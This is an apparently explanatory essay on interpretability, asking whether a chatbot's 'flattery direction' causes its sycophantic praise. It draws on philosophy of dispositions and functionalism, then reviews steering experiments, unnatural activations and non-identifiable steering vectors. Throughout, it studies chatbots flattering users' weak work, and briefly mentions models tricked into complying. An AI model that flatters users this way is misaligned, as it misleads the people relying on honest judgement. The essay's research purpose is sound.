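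A new homeowner might turn off the switches in the fuse box one at a time, see which lights go out, and write "kitchen" beside the third switch from the left. If "the kitchen switch" means whichever switch controls the kitchen, then "the kitchen switch controls the kitchen" is true by definition. But "the third switch from the left controls the kitchen" is a factual claim that rewiring could make false. The owner used the effect to find the switch, but can now identify it by its position. Philosophers call this reference-fixing, where a description picks out what a name refers to without becoming part of the name's meaning.

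Researchers can do the same with a direction. Suppose they search layer 20 for a direction that makes the chatbot flatter, and find the vector v = (0.8, 0.6). To keep the sums short, the layer has only two activations, and the chatbot's tendency to praise depends on a single score. Later layers compute this score as the dot product of the activations with w = (1, 0.5). Adding 2v to the activations changes the score by

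2 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 2.2.

The developers then train the chatbot further. Layer 20 stays the same, but w becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Now adding 2v changes the score by

2 × (0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.

The claim "adding v at layer 20 raises flattery" was true before the extra training and is false after it, so it is a contingent claim. Nobody can tell from the numbers 0.8 and 0.6 whether it is true.

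If "the flattery direction" instead means whichever direction raises flattery when added, the sentence "Adding the flattery direction raises flattery" stays true after the extra training, because the phrase then refers to a different vector. The vector v no longer fits the description, but (−0.6, 0.8) does, since adding twice that vector raises the score by 2.

Philosophers disagree about how the names of dispositions refer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Armstrong identified a disposition such as brittleness with the microstructure that makes a thing brittle. He thought this identity was contingent, because some other structure might have played the same role. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson replied, using an idea from Kripke, that "brittleness" and the name of the microstructure each refer to the same property in every possible situation. If so, the identity could not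 be contingent, and the fact that something else could have made the thing brittle would show that brittleness and the microstructure are different properties.

Interpretability researchers can avoid this dispute by saying what they mean by a label. "The flattery direction" can be a name for v, whatever v does, or it can mean whichever direction produces flattery. Switching between the two meanings is risky. Suppose a monitoring tool displays its measurement of v under the heading "flattery", and the developers retrain the model without changing the tool. The tool may still measure v correctly, but the heading is justified only if someone has checked that v still raises flattery.

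If researchers use flattery only to fix what "v" refers to, and not to define v, then "v causes flattery" is no longer true by definition. But the prompts they used to identify v can't independently confirm that claim, so they still need new prompts to test whether adding v raises flattery.

### What the label still tells us

Explaining an effect by a disposition can be informative even when the disposition is obviously defined by that effect. Davidson points out that "it's water-soluble and was placed in water" implies "it dissolved", but the reverse doesn't hold, because something that dissolved might have done so in acid, for example. Naming the cause therefore still gives information. Jackson has argued that fragility does not itself cause breaking, but he grants that saying a glass broke because it was fragile is not vacuous. The listener learns that the glass broke because of its nature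 and not because of something peculiar about the blow.

Similarly, nobody could tell from the word "brilliant" alone that a particular direction was strong. The developer's instructions might have required the chatbot to praise every business plan. The word might also have come up by chance, because many chatbots choose each token partly at random and sometimes pick one with a fairly low score. Someone who cites the flattery direction claims that neither of these possibilities fully explains the word.

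The prompt may still have caused the praise by strengthening the direction. For example, the user may have written that the plan was his life's work, and that sentence may have strengthened the direction, which then led to the praise. The label rules out only that the prompt produced the praise by a route that bypassed the direction.

How much we learn from the label depends on how common the alternatives are. Suppose researchers examine 100 conversations in which the chatbot praised weak work, and can identify one main cause in each. The praise depended on the direction in 60 of them. In 25, the developer's instructions produced it by another route, and in the other 15 it was a chance result that rarely recurs when the conversation is rerun. Before anyone examines the conversation about the business plan, it could belong to any of these groups. The explanation places it among the 60, which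 helps a developer decide whether to intervene on the direction, rewrite the instructions or do nothing. If the developer already knew that all 100 conversations depended on the direction, the explanation would add very little.

People who speak of "the" flattery direction also suggest that there is only one, which may be false even if that direction has the claimed effect. In the two-activation example, before the extra training, adding 2v raised the praise score by 2.2, and adding twice the vector (1, 0) would have raised it by 2. The vectors for sceptical personas that also reduce sycophancy are a real example.

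The label gives all this information only if it refers to a component whose strength researchers can measure without looking at whether the chatbot flattered. If it were just shorthand for whatever made the chatbot flatter, it would rule nothing out.

### Why it happened this time, and why it happens at all

Suppose a hospital patient sleeps through visiting hours, and her brother asks why. A nurse says that the patient took a soporific, a sleep-inducing drug, at noon. The brother now knows that his sister is probably not exhausted or getting worse, and that she might be awake tomorrow if she takes the drug later. He then asks why this drug makes people sleep, and the nurse says, "Because it's a soporific." He learns nothing from this second answer, although it uses the same word as the first.

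When the brother asked about his sister, the nurse told him which of several possible causes was present. When he asked about the drug, he already knew that it made people sleep and wanted to know how. Similarly, the doctor in Molière's ceremony asks why opium in general makes people sleep. If he had asked why a particular patient was asleep, "He has taken something with a dormitive virtue" would have been a reasonable answer.

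In Generative Science's *Scientific Explanation of Dispositions*, Ian Thompson observes that scientists often treat a disposition as a sign that they have to work harder to find the underlying structure. For opium, he suggests that the explanation might involve morphine's effect on neurotransmitter release in the brain. For salt, it involves sodium and chloride ions, which separate and move through the liquid because of how they interact with water molecules. Thompson adds that salt's solubility may turn out to depend on temperature, which the word "soluble" does not indicate, and that an account of the ions and molecules may explain this too.

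A good answer to why the chatbot flattered this user might be that the flattery direction was unusually strong and that returning it to its usual level removes the praise. But if someone asks why strengthening the direction produces flattery, "because it is the flattery direction" is no better than Argan's answer. A useful answer would describe what the later layers do with the vector. For example, an attention head might carry it from the user's message to the reply, where another layer uses it to raise the scores of words of praise.

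Without such an account, it is hard to predict what the direction will do in other situations, because the same label would fit directions that track different things. If the direction tracks how much the user seems to care about the work, the chatbot might gush over a user's own poem but give a fair opinion of the same poem when it appears to come from a stranger. If the direction instead reflects the style of advertising copy, the chatbot might gush over the stranger's poem too.

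The two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose an incident report correctly attributes the praise of the business plan to the flattery direction, and a reader asks whether the same thing could happen when users ask about their health. A colleague who answers, "Yes, it's the flattery direction," is treating the explanation of one reply as an account of how the direction works. The direction may well produce flattery in medical conversations too, but its name is not evidence that it does.

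### Rewriting a claim to show its content

Ordinary words for dispositions, such as "poisonous", do not state the conditions or the resulting behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts them with explicit phrases such as "disposed to cause death when ingested", which state both. Some philosophers, following Lewis, translate the ordinary word into an explicit phrase before they analyse it. "The flattery direction" also needs translating, because it does not specify how strong the direction has to be, on which prompts, or what counts as flattery.

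Researchers can show what a claim about a label adds by rewriting it in five steps:

1. Replace the label with a description of the component that does not mention the behaviour.
2. Replace words such as "active" with a measured strength or a specific change.
3. Describe the behaviour in a way that people can judge without knowing the component's strength.
4. If the claim is about a particular occasion, state what would have happened if the component's strength had been different.
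5. Cross out whatever is true by definition or was already known from choosing the label. Anything that remains is the claim's empirical content.

Take the sentence "The chatbot flattered the user because the flattery direction was active." After the first four steps, it might read:

"Just before the chatbot wrote 'brilliant', the strength of v at layer 20 was 5, compared with about 1 in a typical reply. If it had been held at 1, independent raters who saw only the plan and the resulting reply would not have called that reply exaggerated."

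There is nothing to cross out, because the researchers chose v using other conversations. Either sentence could have been false, since the strength might have been close to 1, or the raters might have found the praise just as exaggerated with v held down.

The general claim "strengthening the flattery direction makes the chatbot flatter" becomes "adding 6v at layer 20 makes raters more likely to call the chatbot's replies exaggerated." The researchers must discard this claim for the prompts they used to choose v, because they already know the result for those prompts. The claim is still untested on new prompts, as is any claim about adding a smaller multiple of v.

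The final example is "strengthening this direction makes the chatbot flatter because it is the flattery direction." If the label means only that the direction has this effect, the sentence becomes "adding 6v makes the replies more exaggerated because adding 6v makes the replies more exaggerated." The part after "because" repeats the part before it, so the sentence explains nothing. Measuring the effect on more prompts would show how widely it holds, but to explain it, the researchers would still have to find out what the later layers do with v.

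## Whether the functional role or the state that fills it does the causing

The first step in rewriting a claim about "the flattery direction" is to replace the label with a description of the component, such as "v at layer 20". This works for one chatbot, but researchers also make claims about several models at once, such as "Both chatbots flattered their users because of their flattery directions." If the chatbots have different vectors, no single vector can replace the label. "Flattery directions" may then refer to a property the chatbots share, which is that each has some direction that makes it flatter users. Philosophers of mind have long argued about whether such a property can cause anything.

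### Roles and realisers

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. Crane's *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* describes functionalism as identifying mental states with their dispositional connections with other mental states, perceptions and actions. On this view, people in pain are in some physical state or other that bodily damage typically causes and that typically makes them wince, swear or pull away.

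This pattern of causes and effects is the functional role of pain, and the physical state that fills it in a given creature is the role's realiser. The realiser might be the firing of certain nerve cells in humans and something different in Martians. A human and a Martian in pain would still share a role property, the property of having some state that fills the role. Fragility also has several realisers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak.

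Call the chatbot with two activations at layer 20 model A before its extra training and model B after it. Later layers compute the praise score with the vector (1, 0.5) in A and (−0.6, 0.8) in B. Suppose each model gushes whenever its score is above 4. Researchers call v = (0.8, 0.6) the flattery direction in A and u = (−0.6, 0.8) the flattery direction in B.

One user shows model A a weak business plan, and another shows model B a mediocre poem:

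- In A, the activations are (4, 3), so the strength of v is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. The praise score is 4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5, and A gushes.
- In B, the activations are (−3, 4), so the strength of u is (−3) × (−0.6) + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The praise score is also 5, and B gushes.

The vector v produced the praise in A but has no effect on the score in B. The two models still share a role property, because each had a strong direction of the kind that typically causes that model to flatter.

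"Both flattered because of their flattery directions" could mean that the strength of v caused A's praise and the strength of u caused B's. It could also mean that one property shared by both models caused the praise in each. The same ambiguity can arise within a single model, which may have different flattery vectors at layers 12 and 20, or separate ones for facts and opinions, as in Llama-3.1-8B. A researcher who tests v in model A and then writes that "the flattery direction causes flattery in chatbots" has moved from a claim about a vector to a claim about a role.

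### The exclusion argument

*Three theses about dispositions* (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, 1982) argues that dispositions have a causal basis, are distinct from that basis, and are not causally active. The causal basis of a disposition is its realiser.

Their argument for the first claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, supposes that a glass is knocked in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. If the glass is determined not to break, it isn't fragile. If it is determined to break, then some property of the glass, called the causal basis, must be enough to break it when combined with the knock. The basis can't be fragility itself, because other fragile objects have other bases. But if the basis and the knock are enough to break the glass, then "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do", so fragility does nothing.

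The same reasoning seems to apply to the chatbots. The activations (4, 3) and the later layers of model A are enough to produce a praise score of 5.5. Saying that A also has a strong direction of the kind that typically produces flattery does not change the score.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson assume that an effect can't have two sufficient causes operating at once. Schaffer has replied that this happens all the time. For example, when a big rock breaks a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it. The comparison may not apply to model A, because the role property isn't a separate piece of the model in the way that each half is a separate piece of the rock. Yates notes that some functionalists think role properties inherit their causal power from their realisers, and that these functionalists still have to show that this duplication is harmless.

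The exclusion argument would also count against v, which is a more serious difficulty for interpretability researchers. A computer stores the numbers 4 and 3 as electrical states, and another make of chip might store them differently. If a role property causes nothing because its realiser does all the causing, the same is true of activations and the electrical states that realise them, so the strength of v didn't cause the praise either. Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, notes that a realiser may itself be a functional property one level down. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument against the role property but says that v caused the praise has to explain why the argument doesn't also apply to activations.

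### A state that cannot fail to be a cause

Even if an effect can have two sufficient causes, a role property may be too closely tied to its effect to be one of them. Rupert (2006), in *Functionalism, mental causation, and the problem of metaphysically necessary effects*, points out that functionalists define mental states partly by the effects those states are supposed to have. If a state is by definition a cause of some effect e, then saying that it causes e amounts to saying that the state of being a cause of e causes e. We normally expect causal connections to be contingent. A lit match that causes a fire might not have caused one. But a state defined as a cause of e could not have failed to cause e, because it would then have been a different kind of state.

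This resembles the analyticity argument, but Davidson's reply is less helpful here. He showed that we can describe an event by its effect even though the event has no necessary connection with that effect. That is true of v, whose link with flattery disappeared after the extra training. But if a role property consists in having a state that causes flattery, the link is part of the property, however we describe it. Training can then remove the link only by removing the property too.

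Bradley accepts the necessary connection and grants that it conflicts with Hume's principle that distinct things have no necessary connections. He argues that this does little harm, because the basic laws of nature could still be contingent, and so could the fact that anything has the property at all.

For functional terms, he makes a similar point using Carnap's method of splitting a theory into a factual part and a definition. The factual part, which only an experiment can establish, would be "some direction causes flattery in this model." The definition would be "if some direction causes flattery in this model, the flattery direction does."

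Bradley also answers Block, who argued that the definition of a dormitive pill already explains why such pills are correlated with sleep, so we have no reason to suppose there is also a causal law. Bradley replies that the definition itself refers to causation, so anything that satisfies it is a cause of sleep.

Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, doubts that Rupert's problem arises for realistic definitions. Pain typically leads to pain behaviour, but no particular behaviour follows necessarily from it. On a good day, for example, Beebee can have a blood test without wincing. Similarly, a strong flattery direction typically makes a chatbot flatter, but an instruction to be blunt may prevent it. If the definition of the role includes the word "typically", a model can have the role property and still reply without flattery.

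### The letter-maker

Beebee thinks that role properties face a harder problem, which she calls the Causal Role Problem. It starts from the idea that a property is causally relevant to an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it. In one of her examples, John says hello to Jane in an unusually jaunty way. Jane is surprised and says hello back. If John had sounded as dour as usual, she would still have replied, but she would not have been surprised. So his jauntiness was causally relevant to her surprise but not to her reply.

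However, an effect can depend in this way on a property that few people would call a cause. Suppose Jagbir smiles at Jake, and Jake smiles back. Anyone who smiles also has the property of smiling-or-climbing-Everest. Jagbir was in no position to climb Everest, so she could have lacked this property only by not smiling, and then Jake would not have smiled either. His smile therefore depends on her having the property.

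Beebee's main example is closer to a functional state. She defines a letter-maker as anything in a state that typically makes a letter appear on her computer screen and that her presence at the computer typically helps to cause. Fang puts a paw on the "k" key, and a "k" appears. If Fang had not been a letter-maker, no "k" would have appeared. But the paw on the key produced the letter, and Beebee thinks that counting Fang's being a letter-maker as another cause counts the same cause twice. She says the same about taking a soporific and about being in pain, if being in pain is just being in some state that fills a role.

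Fang might have stepped on a different key, or the key might have failed, so being a letter-maker did not make the "k" inevitable. This is why Beebee considers her problem harder than Rupert's. Adding "typically" to a definition removes the necessary connection that worries Rupert, but the double-counting remains. Answering the exclusion argument by appealing to the effect's dependence on the role property doesn't remove the double-counting either, because the "k" depends on letter-making in the same way.

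Including a role property's typical causes in its definition does not make the property a better candidate for a cause. Beebee included such a cause, her own presence, in her definition of a letter-maker, but this did not make letter-making a cause of the "k". Similarly, suppose researchers define the flattery role as one filled by a state that is typically strengthened by signs of the user's pride and typically produces excessive praise. This longer definition does not add another cause alongside v.

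According to Beebee, Pettit disagrees. He thinks that citing a state that has to meet several conditions directs us to a connection between the effect and the other conditions. In the chatbot's case, the connection would be between the user's pride and the praise. Beebee replies that such a connection may be contingent without being causal, like the one between Jake's smile and Jagbir's smiling-or-climbing-Everest. Still, the longer definition does improve the explanation, because the listener learns from it that the praise came from a state that usually responds to the user's pride. Nobody could infer that from a definition that mentions only praise.

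McKitrick's survey of theories of causal relevance supports the opposite view, since the most plausible theories she considers do not exclude dispositions. Beebee could answer that any theory based on dependence alone is too permissive, because it would also count letter-making as causally relevant. Her case rests largely on the judgement that letter-making obviously isn't a cause, and she concedes that her argument may not be decisive. A defender of role properties could accept that letter-making is causally relevant without treating it as an additional cause. Similarly, someone can say that a shelf collapsed under a heavy box, and also that it collapsed under a 30-kilogram box, without believing that there were two boxes.

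Lowering v in model A wouldn't settle the dispute, because philosophers on both sides would predict the same result. If researchers reduce v's strength from 5 to 1, the praise score falls from 5.5 to 1.1 and the gushing stops. But A then no longer has a strong flattery direction of any kind, so it has lost both the realiser and the role property.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, like Beebee, could accept "both flattered because of their flattery directions" if it means that v caused the praise in A and u caused it in B, but they would reject it if it means that a shared role property caused both replies.

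### Identifying the direction with its realiser

Armstrong and Lewis avoid these problems by identifying the mental state with whatever fills its role. Human pain is then a certain physical state, and it causes wincing if that state does. To allow for Martians, Lewis relativises pain to a population, so a creature is in pain when it has the state that fills the pain role for its kind. On this view, "the flattery direction" names v when we are talking about chatbot A and u when we are talking about chatbot B. The sentence about both models is true because it combines two true claims, one about v and one about u.

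Beebee is not sure that this solves the problem. Since v might not have filled the flattery role, she would still ask whether v produced the praise because it is that particular vector or because it fills the role, and she doesn't see how the answer could be "both". Lewis held that no event is essentially a pain. An event that happens to be a pain may essentially be a firing of neurons, and it can still cause wincing.

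According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mumford's position falls between these views. He treats fragility and molecular structure as different properties, but says that a particular glass's fragility is the same thing as its having a certain structure. Similarly, A's having a strong flattery direction during the conversation would be the same thing as v's having a strength of 5, so there wouldn't be two candidates for the cause. Prior objects that if two different properties can share an instance, it is unclear what an instance of a property is.

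A drawback of identifying the direction with its realiser is that a finding about v no longer applies to B. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a population. The realiser changed between A and B even though one is a further-trained version of the other, so in some cases the population might be a single saved version of one model.

This loss of generality matters less than it might seem. "In every chatbot, strengthening the flattery direction produces flattery" is true of many models, but only because researchers wouldn't call something the flattery direction if strengthening it didn't produce flattery. Beebee makes the same point in reply to Antony, who argues that terms which support reliable predictions, as "pain" does, usually express properties that take part in real regularities. She points out that people who have fatal accidents reliably die, but that this is because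 of what "fatal" means.

However, it would be a discovery if the flattery directions of many unrelated models all grew stronger when users expressed pride in their work, because the name doesn't guarantee that. Researchers would then have a reason to group v with u besides the effect that both vectors are named for.

### Program explanation

Jackson and Pettit hold that role properties can help explain an effect, but that their realisers cause it. In their example, a conductor is annoyed because someone coughed. Fred's cough annoyed him, but "someone coughed" adds that a cough from Mary or Harry would have annoyed him too. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit says that a higher-level property programs for an effect if its actual realiser causes the effect and any other possible realiser would have caused it too.

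On this account, "both flattered because of their flattery directions" can be a good explanation even though v and u, not the role they fill, caused the praise. It implies that the praise did not depend on the details of either vector, since another vector that filled the same role would also have produced praise. A developer can infer that the flattery will continue if retraining only replaces one vector with another that fills the same role.

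The definition is strict, though. If a flattery direction only typically produces flattery, some possible realiser might have been strong and still failed to produce it in this conversation. Researchers could say that the role property programs for the praise only if they first specified how strong the direction must be and excluded interference, such as an instruction to be blunt.

Jackson and Pettit later called properties of this kind causally relevant but denied that they are causally efficacious. Beebee accepts the explanations but objects to calling the properties "causally relevant", because she thinks the phrase implies that they do some causing. She reports that Jackson has since written that "functional properties do not do any causing". The disagreement is partly about words, because both sides say that v and u produced the praise and that the shared role helps to explain it.

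### Proportionality and difference-making

Some philosophers argue that a role property can be a better candidate for the cause than its realiser. Yablo argues from proportionality, the idea that a cause should include what the effect required and leave out what made no difference. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the triangle's being red is more proportional to the pecking than its being scarlet. By similar reasoning, he says, a mental event may be "better qualified than its physical basis for the role of cause" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

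Proportionality is already useful within model A. Suppose the activations lie entirely along v, as they did during the conversation about the business plan. Each unit of strength then adds 1.1 to the praise score, so A gushes when the strength is above about 3.6. "The strength of v was 5" is too specific an explanation of the gushing, like "the triangle was scarlet", because a strength of 4 would also have been enough. "The strength of v was above 3.6" is more proportional.

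Whether the role property is more proportional than v depends on how A works. Suppose that whenever researchers hold v at 1, some other direction grows stronger and keeps the praise score above 4. Then the praise depended on A's having some strong flattery direction, whether or not it was v, so the role property is more proportional to the effect. If nothing in A would have taken over from v, the role property doesn't have this advantage, and v is at least as good a candidate for the cause.

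Woodward treats causes as difference-makers. Roughly, a property causes an outcome if intervening on that property alone would change the outcome. Pettit's stricter definition requires the property's presence to program for the effect and its absence to program for the effect's absence.

Holding each model's flattery direction at 1 stops the gushing in both, lowering the praise score from 5.5 to 1.1 in A and from 5 to 1 in B. Holding v at 1 works only in A. The strength of v was 0 when B was reading the poem, and raising it to 1 would have left the praise score at 5. Specifying the direction by its role therefore gives an intervention that works in both models, and someone who accepts Woodward's approach could say that the shared property made the difference in each.

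Beebee thinks Woodward's approach is probably the best answer to the exclusion argument. But she points out that the property of smiling or climbing Everest also passes his test. For almost everyone, the only practical way to intervene on that property is to make them smile or stop smiling, which also changes Jake's response. The test needs a restriction on which properties it applies to, and she expects any sensible restriction to exclude functional properties.

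If a label is defined by its effects, the role property is certain to pass an intervention test, because researchers have already identified v and u by their effects. When holding u at 1 stops the gushing in B, they learn something about u but nothing more about the role.

### Useful without being a cause

If Beebee is right, functionalists have to accept epiphenomenalism about mental properties, the view that these properties have no causal relevance. Many philosophers find this view absurd. Beebee replies that a particular pain can still cause a particular wince, because the pain is an event whose physical properties are causally relevant. "He said 'ouch' because he was in pain" is still a good explanation, since it rules out that he was acting in a play or obeying someone who had threatened him.

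Role properties can also help people control what happens. In Beebee's example, Sally is getting ready too slowly because she thinks her train leaves in half an hour, when it leaves in twenty minutes. A friend who knows nothing about Sally's neurons can change her belief, and therefore the state of her brain, by showing her the timetable.

Beebee contrasts this with a case in which we know the only two properties that cause some outcome and can change either directly. We would then have little practical use for a third property, defined as having some property that typically causes the outcome. Researchers who have found v and u are in this position, since they can adjust either vector without mentioning the flattery role.

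The chatbots' users are more like Sally's friend. A user who writes "please be blunt" may weaken the flattery direction in either model without knowing which vector it is. Researchers who have just begun to study a third model are in between. They know from the role which effect to search for, but the vector they find may be neither v nor u, and they must test its effects in that model.

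## What changing an internal state can show about its causal role

Both sides of the dispute about functional roles agree that v produced the praise in model A, whose rule for computing praise we know. Nobody knows the corresponding rule in a real chatbot, so researchers have to change a direction's strength and infer what the direction does from the resulting behaviour.

### The effect of steering

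Let h stand for a layer's activations on some prompt, and let m(h) be a measure of the behaviour that follows, such as raters' scores for how exaggerated the praise is. The effect of steering with v at strength α is

E(α) = average over prompts of [m(h + αv) − m(h)].

In model A, adding 2v raises the praise score by 2.2 on every prompt, so E(2) = 2.2. In a real network the change varies from prompt to prompt, and different patterns of change can have the same average. For example, the average rise is 2 if the score rises by 4 on half the prompts and stays the same on the rest, or if it rises by 2 on all of them.

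If E(α) is clearly above zero, adding αv can increase the behaviour on prompts like those tested. This is a causal finding because the researchers added αv without changing the prompt or the weights. However, the network may not normally use v, and v may represent enthusiasm or an advertising style, either of which could make raters call the praise exaggerated.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal evidence in interpretability, discuss a vector that reliably makes a model more polite or more likely to refuse requests. They think this evidence shows only that the vector can be used to control refusal, not that the model "has a refusal variable", as people often conclude. The vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that plays no part in the model's ordinary computation, and other vectors may work equally well. To support the stronger claim, they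 would want the vector to work on other kinds of text and to affect little besides refusal. Ideally, changes to it would also combine with the rest of the computation as a causal model predicts.

Researchers can ask three different questions about refusal. They can ask whether certain activations predict it, whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, and, hardest of all, what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which someone tricked it into complying. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the next. A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method had established, although this depended on the interpretation of words such as "encodes".

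"The chatbot praised this plan because v was strong" is a claim about a single case. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because researchers can replay a conversation with the same prompt, weights and random choices, and change only v. A doctor cannot give the same patient both a drug and a placebo on the same morning. Researchers still have to say what value they gave v and what they held fixed, as Joshi and colleagues also insist. The reply may depend on whether all the later layers can respond to the change or some are held at their original values.

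### Power to control and actual contribution

Suppose that one unit of a direction p raises a chatbot's praise score by 0.8, and one unit of another direction q raises it by 0.2. In a steering experiment, p looks four times as important. But in ordinary conversations the strength of p hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while that of q has a standard deviation of 1.5. Multiplying each effect by the typical variation gives

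- p: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- q: 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30

So q produces nearly four times as much of the ordinary variation in praise as p does. Adding five units to p would raise the score by 4, but that would be a change of 50 standard deviations in p.

This calculation assumes that the effects are linear and that p and q vary independently. It also measures only what makes one conversation differ from another. A direction that always had a strength of 5 would contribute nothing on this measure, even if the chatbot could not flatter anyone without it.

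In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering with the changes that occur naturally in two language models, Qwen and Llama. They used function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. To build one, they gave the model prompts with ten worked examples and averaged the outputs of the attention heads that most helped it answer. They added the vector to the activations on shuffled prompts, which contained the same words in the wrong pairs. They chose each model's task, layer and steering strength using separate data, then tested the result on 64 new prompts.

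If a function vector worked by recreating the state that correct examples normally produce, it should work at its natural size. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference between correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank the vectors to natural size, they had almost no effect. The team also compared steering at the original size with a more thorough intervention, which replaced the last token's activations with those from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Steering achieved 54 per cent of that intervention's effect in Qwen and 82 per cent in Llama. Replacing the activations at the chosen layer alone achieved less than 2 per cent.

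The models may still use something like these vectors. Information about the task could be spread over several tokens, or reach the last token only in later layers, in which case a natural change at a single place would have little effect. The experiment also covers only two settings, which the researchers selected because steering worked well there. It does show that a vector can have a large steering effect at a place where the natural change has almost none. In Llama, the steering effect was specific to the vector built for the task, but in Qwen, several other structured directions of the same size also had an effect.

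### Activations the network never produces

Very strong steering can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Suppose a later neuron in model A adds 10 to the praise score whenever the strength of v exceeds 20, but the strength never exceeds 8 in ordinary conversations. Researchers who raise the strength to 25 will see extravagant flattery and may trace it to this neuron, even though the neuron has never affected an ordinary reply.

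In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They consider this harmless to many claims if later layers ignore the difference. It becomes a problem if the unusual activations activate a hidden pathway like the one in the example, because the resulting behaviour may appear to confirm a hypothesis about a different pathway.

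Weakening a direction within its natural range is therefore better than setting it to an arbitrary value. If the strength of v is between 1 and 5 in every ordinary conversation, even removing v, which sets its strength to zero, puts the network in a state it never normally enters. Researchers can instead set v to 1, its level in a typical sober reply, and see whether the praise for the business plan disappears. If it does, the praise depended on v being higher than usual. If the praise remains, v may have been irrelevant, or another pathway may have produced the praise instead.

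*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' replies, includes an automatic check for unnatural activations. It records the average and spread of each component's activations in normal runs, then flags any substituted activation that lies too far from the average. The default limit is two units, on a scale adjusted for the spread. This limit needs to be set carefully, because the ordinary activations of a component with 100 independent dimensions typically lie about 10 units from the average, and a limit of 2 would flag nearly all of them.

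### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that works at natural strengths may not be the only one that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering experiments cannot single out one vector as the one that represents a trait. For small changes, adding αv to the activations changes the token scores by approximately αJv. Here J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each score changes as each activation changes. If some other vector w has no effect on the scores, so that Jw = 0, then

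J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv.

To a first approximation, v and v + w therefore have the same effect. Suppose a layer has three activations and J reads only the first two:

- v = (2, 0, 0), so Jv = (2, 0)
- w = (0, 0, 5), so Jw = (0, 0)
- v + w = (2, 0, 5), so J(v + w) = (2, 0)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For v and v + w it is 4 / (2 × √29), or about 0.37. One research team could find v, another could find v + w, and each could call its vector the flattery direction. No small steering experiment on this prompt would show which of the two, if either, the network uses.

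When researchers measure only one number, many vectors can have the same effect on it even if they change the token scores differently. In model A, later layers compute the praise score with the vector (1, 0.5). Adding (0.5, −1) does not change that score, since 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0. Adding 2v, or (1.6, 1.2), therefore raises the score by 2.2, and so does adding 2v + (0.5, −1), or (2.1, 0.2). In a layer with 4,096 activations, vectors can differ along 4,095 independent directions and still have the same effect on a single linear score.

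Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim on five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they computed a contrastive vector v and added a random vector of length one at right angles to it. They then measured the difference in how automatic classifiers scored the replies, using Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the scores. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen.

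This is weak evidence if v is much longer than the vector added to it. With a v of length 10, the sum would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with v, so the replies would be unlikely to differ much. An appendix to the paper reports a harder test, in which the added vector was as long as v. In Qwen, it changed the token scores by 85 to 105 per cent as much as steering with v had. In Llama, the figure was 54 to 84 per cent.

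Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which the change from v to v plus the added vector was 27 to 53 per cent smaller than the change from v to an unrelated random vector. But switching to an unrelated vector both removes the effect of v and introduces a new one. If the vectors' effects were equal in size and unrelated to one another, the first change would be about 0.71 times the second. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73, so the added vectors in Qwen were probably changing the output substantially, in ways that the trait classifiers did not detect. That fits the point about measuring a single number better than the claim that Jw = 0.

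In another experiment, they compared each contrastive vector with one from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most. The two had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet d stayed below 0.27. Two ineffective vectors would also produce similar scores, so this result is striking only if both vectors strongly changed the trait. A principal component also has no natural sign, so the method does not ensure that it pushes towards politeness rather than away from it. When they compared v with v plus a random vector on different kinds of prompt, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to variable classifier scores, but more variable scores would normally make d smaller.

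*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. It studies tasks in which a model learns that a codename such as "City 12345" stands for London. Steering vectors trained for the same task from different random starting points had low cosine similarity with one another. They also differed from the obvious choice, the activations for the real concept minus those for the codename, although in early layers that vector worked well too.

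Testing more prompts can narrow the choice. The proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath treats the same w as having no effect on any prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose that on a second prompt J picks out the first and third activations. Then v changes the scores by (2, 0) and v + w changes them by (2, 5), so the two are easy to tell apart. A different vector would be equivalent to v on every prompt only if every prompt's J mapped the difference between them to zero, and there may be no such vector.

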